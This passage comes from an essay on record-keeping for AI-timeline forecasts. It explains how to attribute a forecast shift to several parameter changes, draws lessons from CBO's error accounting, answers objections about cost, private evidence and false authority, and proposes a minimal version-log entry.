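Together, the changes shorten the timeline by 24.8 months. The lower requirement accounts for 8.7 months if it is applied first and 6.3 if it is applied second, for an average of 7.5, or 30% of the total. *We need Git for AI Timelines* attributes around half of Kokotajlo's actual 18-month shift to the requirement, but shows no calculation. The extrapolation isn't enough to refute this, because the full model also includes AI's contribution to research and the post lists four changed parameters. The AI Futures Project could settle the question by running the model with all 16 combinations of old and new parameter values.

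The same averaging applies to John Crox's rerun of the Full Takeoff Model, where faster growth and a lower training requirement together moved the date about 11 years earlier. Averaging attributes about four of those years to the faster growth and about seven to the lower requirement.

Frequent small commits don't avoid the problem. If a forecaster committed change A on Monday and change B on Tuesday, the log would list four years under B only because B came second. The choice of baseline has a similar effect in CBO's work. CBO (2026), a working paper on the reconciliation act, measures the act's effects against the January 2025 projections, updated for court decisions and administrative actions up to 10 April. It warns that later changes to tariffs and immigration policy interact with the act, so the act's estimated effect might differ if CBO counted those changes first.

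Modellers should therefore publish the effect of each change alone as well as the combined effect. With two changes, readers can then calculate how much each one contributes in either order, and the average. Bug fixes are an exception and should come first, because readers need to know what the old version would have predicted if the program had worked as described.

The record also needs to give the direction of each effect. In CBO's 2017 review, projections of net interest payments for the coming budget year were on average 5.2% too high. Economic causes contributed 5.6 points and technical causes −0.4, which sum to the total. Ignoring direction, the average errors were 7.5% from economic causes and 3.0% from technical ones. These add up to more than the overall average of 7.7% because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. Similarly, a forecast may stay the same because two large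 changes offset each other, and a record of only the total would not show them.

### Cost, private evidence and false authority

Small teams can reasonably object that they don't have CBO's staff. More than 80 people contributed to CBO's working paper on one act, while the August 2026 update had three authors. Lifland and colleagues write that the update was late partly because they needed time to implement and document their changes to the model. Keeping records also leaves them less time to find mistakes in it.

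Most fields take only minutes to fill in at publication, when the forecaster still has the information. They become difficult or impossible to fill in later, as when Lifland could no longer remember why he had changed his mind in January 2024. Running combinations of changes takes more work, but modellers can limit it to the two or three changes they expect to matter, and three changes need only eight runs. Other useful practices take almost no effort, such as the note the AI Futures Project added to the top of its January 2026 clarification to send readers to the April forecasts. The full record would be excessive for a single extrapolation in a blog post.

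A more fundamental objection is that much of an AI forecast comes from judgement and private information, which nobody can rerun. An archive can preserve the number Kokotajlo chose but not his reasons for finding it plausible. But readers can test how much the forecast depends on that number. His simple model of coding uplift started from an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20. Lifland and colleagues list the evidence he considered for the starting uplift. The table keeps the other two values fixed.

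| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | May 2029 |
| 1.7 | Greenblatt's private estimate, for all AI research labour | August 2028 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's judgement | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |

METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part in the study. Kokotajlo suspected that Anthropic's staff overestimated their uplift. Readers may weigh these biases differently, but they can see that replacing Kokotajlo's judgement with Greenblatt's private figure would delay the date by only about three months, while using METR's lowest figure would delay it by almost two years. Forecasters who can't reveal a private number can still report what the model predicts without it. This shows readers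 how much of the forecast they have to take on trust, although it doesn't verify the evidence.

The third objection is that a tidy record could make guesses look like measurements. Version 2.0.0 sounds like a tested product, and a statement that one change moved the date by 3.4 months sounds like a measured effect. CBO's experience shows that careful accounting doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. Its 2017 review found that its projections of net interest payments for the sixth year ahead were on average 54% too high. The accounting did help explain the error, because CBO could trace 50 of the 54 percentage points to economic causes, mainly interest-rate forecasts that were too high.

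Modellers can reduce the risk by labelling each important input as a measurement, a private report or a guess, and by rounding the shifts. They should also repeat the runs with other seeds, and report "no clear change" if the shift is no larger than the differences between seeds. Some readers will still trust a numbered forecast more than they should. But a forecast without a record can also look authoritative, as the newspaper reports of January 2026 showed, and is harder to correct.

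### The smallest record worth keeping

A team that finds the full record too much work can keep one short entry for each published forecast, together with a frozen copy of the files. For the corrected toy model, the entry might read:

> **Version 1.0.1, 4 May 2026.** The median arrival year for the technology across 10,000 runs is now 2032; it was 2028. This version fixes an error in which the program drew one delay and used it twice. The probabilities are unchanged. The archived folder contains the code, probabilities, start date and seed.

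The entry identifies the version, the event and the statistic, and gives the old result, the new one and the reason for the change. It omits a model description because the one in the original publication still applies until the model's structure changes. If the modellers made several changes at once, they should list all of them, even if they had no time to measure each one's effect, because someone with the archived folders can measure the effects later.

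The previous value, marked "was", is the most important part of the entry, and the AI Futures Project's correction notes of January 2026 lacked it. Forecasters who don't use a model can keep the same entry without the archived folder. For example, in December 2022 Kokotajlo could have written "AGI, my median: 2027 (was 2029)" and added a sentence on what had changed his mind.
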